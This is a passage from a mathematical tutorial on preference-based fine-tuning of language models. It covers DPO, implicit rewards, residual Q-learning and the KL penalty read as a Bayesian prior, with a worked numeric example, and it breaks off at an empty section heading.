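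Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown π* with the policy π that they wanted to train, and looked for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of those choices:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ) ]

An ordinary reward model is trained with the same loss, with r(y) in place of each log-ratio. DPO is therefore reward modelling with the reward expressed as a log-ratio, and finding the optimal policy for that reward takes no separate step.

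In the running example with β = 1, training starts at π = π_ref. Every log-ratio is zero, so the model predicts that people choose at random, and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the lowest possible loss is 0.510. The loss reaches this minimum only when the log-ratio for B is 1 higher than the log-ratio for A, and the log-ratio for C is 2 higher. The only probability distribution that satisfies this is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty.

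Each training step raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with a weight proportional to σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. This sigmoid is the probability that the current model gives to the opposite choice, and it lets training stop at the optimum. There, C wins 88.1% of its comparisons with A, each with a weight of 0.119, and A wins the other 11.9%, each with a weight of 0.881, so their effects cancel. With equal weights, C's wins would always outweigh A's, and the gap between C and A would keep growing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights could make a model degenerate.

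### The reference policy as the zero point of the reward

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, exactly one reward among those that differ only by a constant has the form β log(π/π_ref). This reward has Z = 1, and in the example it is (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

The reference policy thus sets the zero point of the reward. An answer's implicit reward is positive if the trained policy gives it more often than the reference policy does, and negative if less often. If the reference policy gave all three answers equal probability, the same comparisons would produce the rewards (−1.309, −0.309, 0.691) and the policy (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The differences between rewards would still be 1 and 2, because they come from people's choices, but the policy would change because it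 also depends on the reference policy.

This also explains why the DPO loss has no separate penalty. RLHF trains the policy on r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If r is the implicit reward of the target policy π*, this becomes

β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β log( π*(y) / π(y) )

The reward is the target policy's log-ratio and the penalty is the current policy's log-ratio, both relative to π_ref. When the current policy reaches the target, the reward and penalty cancel for every answer. DPO needs only one log-ratio to predict people's choices and measure how far the policy has moved from the reference.

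DPO merges reward inference with policy optimisation, so β is part of its loss and a developer has to fit the policy to the comparisons again for each new value. With RLHF, a developer can fit a reward model once and reuse it to try several values of β.

The zero point also explains why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training. The average implicit reward of the reference policy's own answers is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ (−0.327 in the example). As Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in 2024, developers often train the reference policy with SFT on the preferred answers. To the extent that the reference policy has learned to reproduce those answers, their average log-ratio must fall.

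### From whole answers to tokens

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss token by token. The soft Q-function of a token is its own reward plus the reference term and the soft value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

The soft-optimal policy satisfies β log π*(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so

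β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Each token's implicit reward is its true reward plus a potential-shaping term. When we sum over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, as they did for SFT, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, V(s_0). Both answers have the same prompt, so V(s_0) cancels when we compare them, just as β log Z did.

Suppose, as before, that B and C share a first token and differ in their second. The reward arrives only at the end of each answer, and β = 1.

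| Token | π_ref | π* | Reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0 | −1.027 |
| First token of B and C | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0 | 0.496 |
| Second token of B | 0.6 | 0.356 | 1 | −0.523 |
| Second token of C | 0.4 | 0.644 | 2 | 0.477 |

The shared token has a true reward of 0, but its implicit reward is 0.496 because it leads to better answers. The second token of B has a true reward of 1, but its implicit reward is negative because ending with C would have been better. The totals for B and C are −0.027 and 0.973, the same as when each answer was a single action.

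A policy trained on judgements of whole answers therefore contains a score for every token. Rafailov and colleagues examined whether these scores identify mistakes. In one example, they changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position in a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The DPO model's implicit rewards singled out these errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they showed only a few examples and did not measure how often the scores identify mistakes.

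They also proved that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one in text generation. The proof works backwards from the end of each text. The last token's reward determines its Q-value, which determines the soft value one step earlier, and so on back to the prompt. This works because a text only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state.

Any language model's logits are therefore the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. On its own, this isn't very informative, since it is also true of an untrained network with random weights. The reward in a DPO model is meaningful because the model was fitted to people's choices.

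However, the theory predicts that searching for the text with the highest penalised reward is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the soft-optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step. Keeping five candidates improved a DPO model's win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and reduced the win rate, which they took as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward. The results are consistent with the theory but do not rule out explanations other than the reward interpretation.

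### Comparisons in control tasks

DPO requires both answers to start from the same prompt so that V(s_0) cancels. In robotics, people often compare short clips that start in different situations, and the next state may be partly random. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) introduced a method for this setting at about the same time as DPO.

Like IQ-Learn, inverse preference learning (IPL) trains a Q-function and calculates the reward as Q(s, a) − γ V(s′). It sums these rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model, and adjusts Q to fit people's choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates V at the same time, so that Q is the Q-function of an optimal policy.

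The level of the reward is a bigger problem in IPL than in DPO. Adding 1 to every reward does not affect the predicted choices, but in a task that never ends it adds 100 to every Q-value when γ = 0.99. Unless the reward level is constrained, the Q-values can keep growing during training. DPO avoids this because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. For IPL, Hejna and Sadigh added a penalty on squared rewards, much like the one in IQ-Learn. Without the penalty, IPL's score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on a simulated hopping task and from 59.9 to 4.9 on a walking task.

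With the penalty, IPL provably converges to the optimal policy for the regularised reward if the loss is strictly convex and the reinforcement learning algorithm converges. The proof covers only tasks small enough to store a separate Q-value for every state and action, so it does not guarantee the same result for neural networks.

The implicit reward worked about as well as an explicit one on most tasks. On six of eight datasets with human comparisons, IPL scored higher than Hejna and Sadigh's own version with a separate reward model, or within 5% of it. IPL was clearly worse on the other two, including one hopping dataset where it scored 74.5 to the other version's 103.0. Its results varied less between training runs, but they note that training can be unstable because the reward and the policy change together.

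In a task with only one step, there is no next state, so Q is the reward. If the policy also has a KL penalty and we drop IPL's reward regulariser, which penalises squared rewards, the IPL loss becomes the DPO loss. Similarly, when learning from demonstrations, IQ-Learn without its reward regulariser is SFT.

### When a separate reward model makes no difference

If a policy can contain its own reward model, what does RLHF gain by training a separate one? Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under certain assumptions it gains nothing. They start by describing fine-tuning as the minimisation of a single objective:

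KL(data‖π) + β KL(π‖π_ref)

For demonstrations, the first term is the forward KL that SFT minimises. For comparisons, the policy predicts people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model, using its log-probabilities as rewards. The second term is the usual reverse KL penalty.

On this view, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy by different methods. RLHF minimises a forward KL to fit the reward model, then a reverse KL to fit the policy to that reward. DPO fits the policy directly to the data.

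The single objective is better understood as a template than an exact description of both methods. Swamy and colleagues simplify it by setting β = 1 and replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. In the example, the policy that best predicts people's choices is then (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). This policy does not minimise the sum of the two terms, because a small move towards equal probabilities would increase the entropy while barely affecting the fit. The theorems avoid this problem because they compare the methods directly.

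With no reference policy, RLHF produces the same policy as choosing π directly to maximise the likelihood of the comparisons, provided that the functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. Both methods then optimise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so the best reward is r = log π, where π is the maximum-likelihood policy. Reinforcement learning then recovers π, because the soft-optimal policy for this reward is proportional to exp(log π) = π.

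The proof also assumes that both the reward model and the policy reach their optimum. It does not require unlimited data, a policy that can represent any distribution, or people whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If their preferences are cyclic, so that no reward fits them exactly, both methods still arrive at the same imperfect fit.

**RLHF equals DPO.** With a reference policy, the proof also assumes realisability, meaning that the network can represent the best policies among all possible policies, both with and without the reference term. This assumption is needed because the DPO optimum is the product of the maximum-likelihood policy and the reference policy, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, multiplying (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) by (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rescaling gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), as before. A network that can represent both policies may be unable to represent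 their product, because each next-token probability would depend on a sum over every possible continuation.

Both proofs assume a unique optimum for simplicity. If there are several, the theorems only guarantee that the methods have the same set of optima. Suppose people compare A with C but never see B. Any policy that makes C 2.956 times as likely as A fits the comparisons perfectly, whether it gives B a probability of 1% or 90%. RLHF and DPO could then reach different policies without contradicting the theorems. Real training also doesn't reach an exact optimum, and the two approaches performed differently in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

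**Linear SPIN equals SFT.** Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating each demonstrated answer as preferred to an answer sampled from the policy itself. Swamy and colleagues analysed a version that replaces the logistic loss with a linear one and always samples from the current policy. Its gradient is the SFT gradient plus a term from the sampled answers, whose average is

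Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. For example, take the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and slightly increase the logit for A. The log-probability of A rises at a rate of 0.821, while those of B and C fall at a rate of 0.179. Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, the changes cancel: 0.179 × 0.821 − 0.821 × 0.179 = 0.

This theorem requires neither matching classes nor realisability, and it applies at every step of training, not only at the optimum. The proof depends on the loss being linear. With a logistic loss, each pair has its own weight, so the contributions from the sampled answers generally do not cancel. The result also concerns the average gradient. In a finite batch, the policy's own answers add noise to the SFT update.

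## The reference policy as a stand-in for an unknown reward

So far we have treated the reference policy as a fixed starting point and penalised the trained policy for moving away from it. But the reference policy was also trained, usually to be good at something, and the penalty also protects that ability. Some researchers therefore treat the penalty as a second reward, for the old task, and add it to the reward for the new one.

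### The reward inside the penalty

A KL penalty splits into an entropy bonus, β H(π), and an expected reward of β log π_ref(y). In the running example with β = 1, adding log π_ref = (−0.693, −1.204, −1.609) to the rewards 0, 1 and 2 gives totals of (−0.693, −0.204, 0.391). With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the optimal policy for these totals is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), the same π* as before.

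If the reference policy copies an expert who gives A, B and C with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then log π_ref is also the reward that maximum-entropy IRL infers from the expert's answers. A developer could run IRL on the expert, add the inferred reward to the new reward and train a policy on the sum. This would produce π*, the same policy that the KL penalty produces without the IRL step.

The reference policy can stand in for an unknown reward even if it does not copy an expert. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that any policy π_ref that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward α log π_ref when the entropy coefficient is α.

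In tasks with several steps, other rewards explain the same policy. Suppose π_ref is soft-optimal for an unknown reward r_old, with entropy coefficient α_old and discount γ. Then

α_old log π_ref(a|s) = r_old(s, a) + γ V_old(s′) − V_old(s)

where V_old is the soft value under the old reward. The log-probability is the old reward plus potential shaping, so replacing one with the other does not change which policy is best.

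In RLHF, the policy receives this second reward far more often than the first. Rafailov and colleagues note that token-level PPO in effect gives a reward of β log π_ref for every token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. A 200-token answer therefore receives 200 rewards from the reference policy and one from the reward model.

### Training on a reward nobody knows

*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to add a requirement to a policy that already does something well, such as making a driving policy keep to the right-hand lane. The target is the soft-optimal policy for ω r_old + r_new, where ω sets the weight of the old reward. If the policy was learned by imitating people, r_old is unknown. One could infer it with IRL first, but practical IRL algorithms have to learn a policy and a reward together, which can work badly.

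Their method works with the difference between two soft Q-functions. Let Q_old belong to the old reward and Q_sum to the combined one:

Q_sum(s, a) = ω r_old(s, a) + r_new(s, a) + γ V_sum(s′)

ω Q_old(s, a) = ω r_old(s, a) + ωγ V_old(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the old reward and leaves the residual Q-function:

Q_R(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + γ [ V_sum(s′) − ω V_old(s′) ]

The old value V_old is still unknown, but V_sum contains it too. By definition V_sum(s′) = α_new log Σ exp( Q_sum(s′, a′) / α_new ), where α_new is the new policy's entropy coefficient, and

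Q_sum(s′, a′) = Q_R(s′, a′) + ω α_old log π_ref(a′|s′) + ω V_old(s′)

The last term is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the sum as + ω V_old(s′) and cancels the term that the previous formula subtracts. That leaves

Q_R(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + γ α_new log Σ exp( [ Q_R(s′, a′) + ω α_old log π_ref(a′|s′) ] / α_new )

The new policy is proportional to exp( [ Q_R + ω α_old log π_ref ] / α_new ). If the next state is random, the formula averages over it. The old entropy coefficient α_old is usually also unknown, but it appears only in the product w = ω α_old, which a developer can tune as a single number.

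In the two-token version of the example, B and C share a first token, after which the reference policy ends with B 60% of the time and C 40%. With all coefficients at 1, the formula gives Q_R = log(0.6 e¹ + 0.4 e²) = 1.523 for the shared token and Q_R = 0 for A. The reference policy gives both first tokens a probability of 0.5, so the new policy picks the shared token with probability 0.5 e^1.523 / (0.5 e^1.523 + 0.5) = 0.821, which is the correct value.

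Learning a Q-function for the new reward alone and adding it to the old one makes the shared token too likely in the example, with a probability of 0.910. This is because each Q-function is calculated as if later choices will serve only its own reward, and each includes its own entropy bonus. Fine-tuning methods that apply a KL penalty at every policy update, but leave it out of the future values, are equivalent to adding the Q-functions in this way. Li, Tang and colleagues found that this approach did much worse than their method on a simulated parking task.

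In that task the old reward is for parking in the right slot and the new one is for not touching the slot's boundaries.

| Policy | Parks successfully | Never touches the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old reward | 99.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, after residual Q-learning | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| Imitation of that policy with GAIL | 70.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, after residual Q-learning | 83.6% | 66.1% |
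| Trained on both rewards | 99.3% | 74.2% |

The imitation policy even got better at the old task, probably because the boundary rule kept the car near the slot. In theory, training on both rewards should lead to the same kind of policy as residual Q-learning, but the policy in the last row touched the boundaries far more often. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute such differences to approximation errors in the networks.

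They also subtracted a KL penalty from the new reward and trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds its own entropy bonus. SAC failed to find a policy that could park. They concluded that staying close to a policy in probability does not guarantee that the new policy can still do the old task, which is true of KL in general but doesn't explain this failure well. Splitting the penalty into an entropy term and a log π_ref term shows that their KL objective has the same form as residual Q-learning with a larger entropy coefficient. SAC also failed on the new reward plus a weighted log π_ref, an objective they prove equivalent to their own method. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the KL objective is equivalent too when the coefficients match. The more likely cause is SAC's difficulty in learning Q-values from log-probabilities.

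*Residual-MPPI* (2024) uses the log-probabilities in the same way, but in a planner that simulates many short action sequences and picks the best. With a dynamics model trained on only 2,000 steps, it earned about as much total reward on three simulated robots as a residual version of SAC that had explored for 4 million steps. It also beat planners that had access to the old reward. The shaping term may be part of the reason, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead benefits from a reward that already includes V_old.

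### What has to match

V_old cancels only if the old and new tasks have the same discount. Suppose the reference policy in the two-token example was trained with γ = 1 and the new training uses γ = 0.9. The old soft value after the shared token is −0.693, so the shaping terms for B and C now add up to −0.693 + 0.9 × 0.693 = −0.069 instead of zero, while those for A still add up to zero. The change in discount therefore unintentionally penalises both B and C by 0.069 relative to A.

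The dynamics must also match. A driver may cross a bridge every day only because it leads home. If the bridge now leads somewhere else, log π_ref still rewards crossing it, because the log-probability combines the reward for an action with the value of the state that action used to lead to. Text generation avoids this problem because its dynamics never change.

The entropy coefficient determines how much the old reward counts. A KL penalty of strength β adds β log π_ref, which is the old reward multiplied by β/α_old, plus shaping. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025), which carries residual Q-learning over to methods that adjust a policy directly, starts from the objective

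expected total of r_new + w log π_ref + α_new H(π)

and obtains the KL penalty by setting w = α_new = β. Penalised training then maximises exactly r_old + r_new only if β = α_old as well. If the reference policy had α_old = 0.5, its old reward would be 0.5 log π_ref, and a penalty with β = 1 would count that reward double.

Nobody knows α_old for a language model or can infer it from the model's answers, because halving both the reward and the entropy coefficient leaves the policy unchanged. So "old reward plus new reward" describes RLHF only up to an unknown relative weight between the two.

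### Separate weights for the reward and the entropy

A KL penalty forces w and α_new to be equal, but the derivation does not require this. Giving them different values changes the example's policy as follows.

| Weight on log π_ref (w) | Entropy coefficient (α_new) | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| 2 | 1 | (0.316, 0.310, 0.374) |
| 1 | 2 | (0.250, 0.320, 0.430) |
| 2 | 2 | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) |

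The first and last rows are KL penalties with β = 1 and β = 2. Doubling only the weight on log π_ref makes A slightly more likely than B, because A's advantage under the old reward now outweighs B's under the new one. Doubling only the entropy coefficient makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order. Raising β makes both changes at once, though a developer may have wanted only one.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates the two weights to get more varied output from language models. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference policy favours neither. The difference in reward is log 4, and with β = 0.1, at the upper end of the usual range, the soft-optimal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. An entropy coefficient of 1 would lower this to 80%. A larger β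 would also do so, but would tie the model more closely to the reference policy.

Their method, soft preference learning, changes the DPO loss so that α_new multiplies log π and w multiplies log π_ref. Its optimum is the ordinary DPO policy (with β = w) raised to the power w/α_new and rescaled to sum to 1. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, the usual way to get more variety, but it acts on whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature acts on each token separately and can change how the answers rank by probability. At temperature 2, the example's π* becomes (0.318, 0.291, 0.391) when temperature is applied token by token, so A becomes more probable than B. Applying it to whole answers gives the third row of the table, where B remains more probable than A.

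When Slocum and colleagues asked for short stories about a doctor, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO kept choosing the same name. Raising the temperature to 1.4 added variety but also many non-words, while soft preference learning with α_new/w = 2 added similar variety with much less damage. Quality fell at higher values of α_new/w. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement in the training data is noise, which a sharper policy usefully averages out.

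### What the reference policy was good at

Every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward, so the view that a language model is soft-optimal for an unknown reward can never be false. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Whether the view is worth keeping is an empirical question, and Pronovost and colleagues designed experiments that come close to isolating it.

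Pronovost and colleagues study a setting in which a supervisor stops a robot when it does something unacceptable but never says what it should do instead. Many policies avoid being stopped, so a regularisation term is needed to select one. They prove that even as the weight on this term shrinks towards zero, the selected policy is the soft-optimal policy for a specific reward. That reward is log π_ref if the term is a KL penalty and zero if it is an entropy bonus.

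In a simulated lunar lander task, a supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with an entropy bonus learned to stay away from the ground, while the one trained with the KL penalty learned to land. The two objectives differed only in the reward contained in the KL penalty, which in this task supplied the goal of landing.

They then trained a reference policy on the supervisor's stops alone, so that it should encode no useful reward. It landed successfully almost half the time, but further training with a KL penalty barely changed its success rate. A reference policy's success rate is therefore a poor guide to what the penalty will contribute.

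Pronovost and colleagues also bound the loss from using log π_ref in place of the true reward. If the two differ by at most ε for every permitted action, the resulting policy's average reward is within 2ε + log|A| of the best, where |A| is the number of actions. The log|A| term disappears if the comparison is with the best entropy-regularised policy. The bound is of limited use because reward shaping counts towards ε even when it doesn't change the best policy. In the example, the shared token has a log-probability of −0.693 and an old reward of 0, so shaping alone makes ε at least 0.693.

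### A cloned policy as its own reward

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses the same identity when there is no new reward. It starts with behaviour cloning, defines the reward as α log(π_clone/π_prior), where π_prior is usually uniform, and then trains the cloned policy further on that reward. The formula is the same as DPO's implicit reward, but the data are demonstrations instead of comparisons.

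The second stage needs a lower entropy coefficient than α, because otherwise the clone is already optimal and training would change nothing. In the running example, halving the coefficient turns a clone at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). With one step, this only sharpens the clone. The second stage helps in longer tasks, where small errors take a cloned policy into states that the expert never visited. The reward is meant to be positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in unfamiliar states, so maximising it favours returning to states the expert visited.

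This works only if the cloned policy falls back to the prior in unfamiliar states. Ordinary networks tend to output extreme actions there instead, so Watson, Huang and Heess designed a network that approximately reverts to the prior. They also found that training with a plain entropy bonus could make the policy diverge, so they replaced the bonus with a KL penalty towards the clone. The clone therefore enters the objective twice, through the explicit reward and through the penalty.

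On a small test problem with known dynamics, the method scored 0.257, compared with 0.200 for plain cloning and 0.266 for the expert. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, it matched or beat cloning, while methods that train a policy against a changing reward struggled. IQ-Learn quickly unlearned a cloned starting policy because its reward started out random. However, if a clone trained on many demonstrations still couldn't do a task, further training didn't help it succeed, as with an insertion task learned from images. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the reward depends on the environment in which the expert acted, so it has the same problem as log π_ref when the dynamics change.

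### Inferring only what is missing

If the reference policy already reflects most of a person's reward, IRL only has to find the rest. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a robot whose human supervisor takes over when it behaves wrongly and hands back control afterwards. It models the person's reward as r_old + θ · f, where f lists the features on which the person and the robot disagree and θ gives their weights.

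Maximum-entropy IRL fits θ by comparing the features in the segments the person controlled with those the current policy produces. The old reward affects this comparison only through the policy's behaviour, and residual Q-learning can produce that policy without knowing r_old. MEReQ therefore alternates between adjusting θ and updating the policy in a simulator until θ settles. The person then supervises the new policy, and the cycle repeats until interventions are rare enough. The method also treats the early part of each stretch without an intervention as acceptable behaviour, which gives it extra data without more work from the person.

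One task was highway driving. The old reward was for speed and avoiding collisions, and the person also wanted the car in the right-hand lane. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a target, and the person wanted it to push near the base so that the bottle wouldn't tip over. The table shows how many time steps of expert control each method needed before the expert intervened only 5% of the time.

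| Method | Highway, simulated expert | Bottle, simulated expert | Highway, human | Bottle, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 2,252 | 2,342 | 654 | 423 |
| IRL for the whole reward, starting from the old policy | 4,330 | 2,976 | 1,270 | 564 |
| IRL for the whole reward, starting from a random policy | 4,363 | 5,298 | 2,482 | 879 |

When IRL had to infer the whole reward, starting from the old policy made almost no difference on the simulated highway at this threshold. It did help at a looser threshold, where getting interventions down to 10% took 1,612 time steps on average instead of 2,871. In the simulated bottle task, it helped only in the first round of data collection, after which the policy needed as much intervention as one initialised at random. MEReQ keeps log π_ref in the objective throughout. Its advantage is large on the highway but less certain in the bottle task, where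 the confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap when the expert is simulated. The human tests had only three trials per method.

The method was also tested under favourable conditions. The designer has to know which features the old reward lacks, which is a large part of what IRL is normally used to find out. Chen, Tang and colleagues also trained their old policies on known rewards, so the results don't show how well the approach works when the old policy is an imperfect imitation of people.

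MEReQ adds the old reward to a residual that excludes it, whereas RLHF adds log π_ref to a reward model fitted to people's overall judgements. Adding log π_ref made sense in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, because people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent. But if people already consider coherence when they compare answers, RLHF counts it twice. Suppose that rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C capture everything people want. An entropy bonus alone then gives probabilities of (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). A KL penalty lowers C to 0.529 and raises A to 0.179 only because the expert habitually answered A, and the reward view gives no reason to want that change.

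## The reference policy as a prior belief or as a limit on training

There is a reason to hold C down to 0.529 if the reference policy's tendencies are evidence about what to write. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as a prior, the reward as new evidence, and the penalised optimum as the result of combining them. A more modest reading is that the penalty only stops training from moving the policy too far or too fast. The difference matters in practice because a prior should stay fixed, while a limit on training can move with the policy.

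### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* has this form, except that exp(r/β) can exceed 1. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward fixes this without changing π*. In the running example with β = 1, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Imagine a judge who approves A, B and C with these probabilities. The judge approves 37.8% of the answers drawn from π_ref, and

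P(C | approved) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.378 = 0.529

which is the probability of C under π*. A developer could therefore sample from π* with no training at all, by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding those the judge rejects. Korbak and colleagues regard such filtering and penalised reinforcement learning as two ways of approximating the same posterior.

Training corresponds to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence:

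log Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ≥ Σ π(y) log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The right-hand side is J(π)/β, which is less than the left-hand side by exactly KL(π‖π*). The algebra is the same as in the original derivation of π*, but the penalty now follows from Bayes' rule instead of being an extra term added because it works.

β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares exp(r), as if a second, independent judge had approved the same answer. Nothing in Bayes' rule determines how many judges a reward is worth, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings. They also note that it had not explained why reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for π* does supply part of an explanation. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal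 distribution with standard deviation s, then π* improves on the reference by exactly s√(2 KL) for every β. But the pattern appeared in policies partway through training, which need not match π* for any β.

### Collapse onto a single answer

Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always answers C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases of repetitive, less fluent text in translation, summarisation and dialogue. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the correct optimum. They argue that a language model should not produce only one output, even if that output is the best. For example, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most likely output is often poor.

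Some observed collapse has a different cause. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, although extra mentions earned nothing. Every text with one mention was already optimal, so the objective did not favour a narrower range of texts, and the training process must have caused the narrowing. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* suggests that the update rule contributes, and proposes a variant in which updates stop once the model correctly predicts an action's value. A KL penalty discourages both kinds of collapse, but the argument about the optimum explains only the kind caused by the objective.

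### Whether reinforcement learning is the wrong frame

The penalised objective is still an expected reward, with r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, but that reward depends on the policy being trained and so changes at every step. Korbak and colleagues consider this reward formulation a redescription that happens to be available for reverse KL. Generative distributional control (GDC), a method from Khalifa and colleagues, minimises the forward KL from a target distribution to the policy, as SFT does with its training data. This objective averages over the target's answers instead of the policy's own, so it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

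"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" concludes that RLHF works because it trains the policy to match a target distribution. Divergence minimisation works well on its own, but the policy degenerates if reinforcement learning is used without it.

This shows that a developer can train a policy without reward maximisation, but the reward is still needed to define the target π*. If the policy can represent π*, both directions of KL have the same optimum, so the dispute is mostly about how to train the policy to reach it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) found that distribution matching, like reinforcement learning, can suffer from noisy gradients. Adding a baseline, which subtracts a typical score from each sample's score and is the standard remedy in reinforcement learning, made distribution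 matching more stable and efficient.

Inference cannot fully replace reinforcement learning either. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular approximation of reinforcement learning as inference can do badly on very basic problems where an agent must balance exploring against exploiting what it knows. This criticism is weaker when a fixed reward model can score any answer.

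More usefully, the Bayesian view separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Suppose the only requirement is never to answer A. Conditioning the reference policy on this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the relative frequency of B and C unchanged. A developer could filter samples to check whether this is the desired behaviour before training the model. If it is, and the trained model still misbehaves, the approximation is at fault.

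### Should a model choose its answers at random?

In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter accepted the distinction between target and approximation but doubted that the target was the right goal. The commenter wrote that the best action is not random, so a model should often give the one output that looks best in light of its beliefs. Standard Bayesian decision theory supports this view. A doctor who thinks one diagnosis is 53% likely does not choose a treatment at random. Moreover, 0.529 is the share of C among approved answers, not a degree of belief that C is correct. Bayes' rule explains how to calculate π*, but a further argument is needed to justify sampling from it.

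One such argument is that variety helps when a model gets several attempts. The commenter replied that the reward should then account for variety. Suppose a question has one right answer, which is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that always answers A succeeds half the time, however many attempts it gets. A model that draws two answers independently with those probabilities succeeds 60% of the time. But a model that remembers its first attempt can answer A and then B, with no randomness, and succeed 80% of the time. Rewarding a model for solving the problem after earlier attempts have failed would produce this behaviour, whereas keeping it close to web text would do so indirectly at best.

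This commenter thought the penalty mainly keeps the policy exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. Another thought PPO could do this without a penalty in the reward, because the algorithm already limits how far each update moves the policy.

One answer from defenders of the Bayesian reading was that, if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, staying close to existing data is part of that aim. One participant doubted that human feedback would ever be good enough for tasks such as telling the truth, which would make the data an important safeguard. Another suggested that web text already contains much of human knowledge, reasoning and values, so the reward model has to learn only a correction and be accurate only on text that resembles web text. On this view, as on the view of log π_ref as an added reward, the reference policy contains information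 about what people want. Unlike an added reward, though, a prior matters because the reward model may be wrong, so it should matter less as the reward model improves.

Some evidence suggests that a KL penalty does more than preserve variety. If that were all it did, an entropy bonus would work as well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and no reference policy struggles in online training, where the model learns from its own new outputs. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a prior under which every string of tokens is equally likely. If one string in a million made sense, sensible text would need a reward advantage of log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 at β = 1 to receive half the probability, and the real proportion is far smaller. Even with a good prior, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty can fail when very large errors in the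 reward are not rare enough.

The disagreement is partly about what a language model is for. One participant said it could be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a distribution over texts. The case for a deterministic answer is stronger for a system that uses tools to complete tasks than for one that writes stories.

### A reference policy that moves

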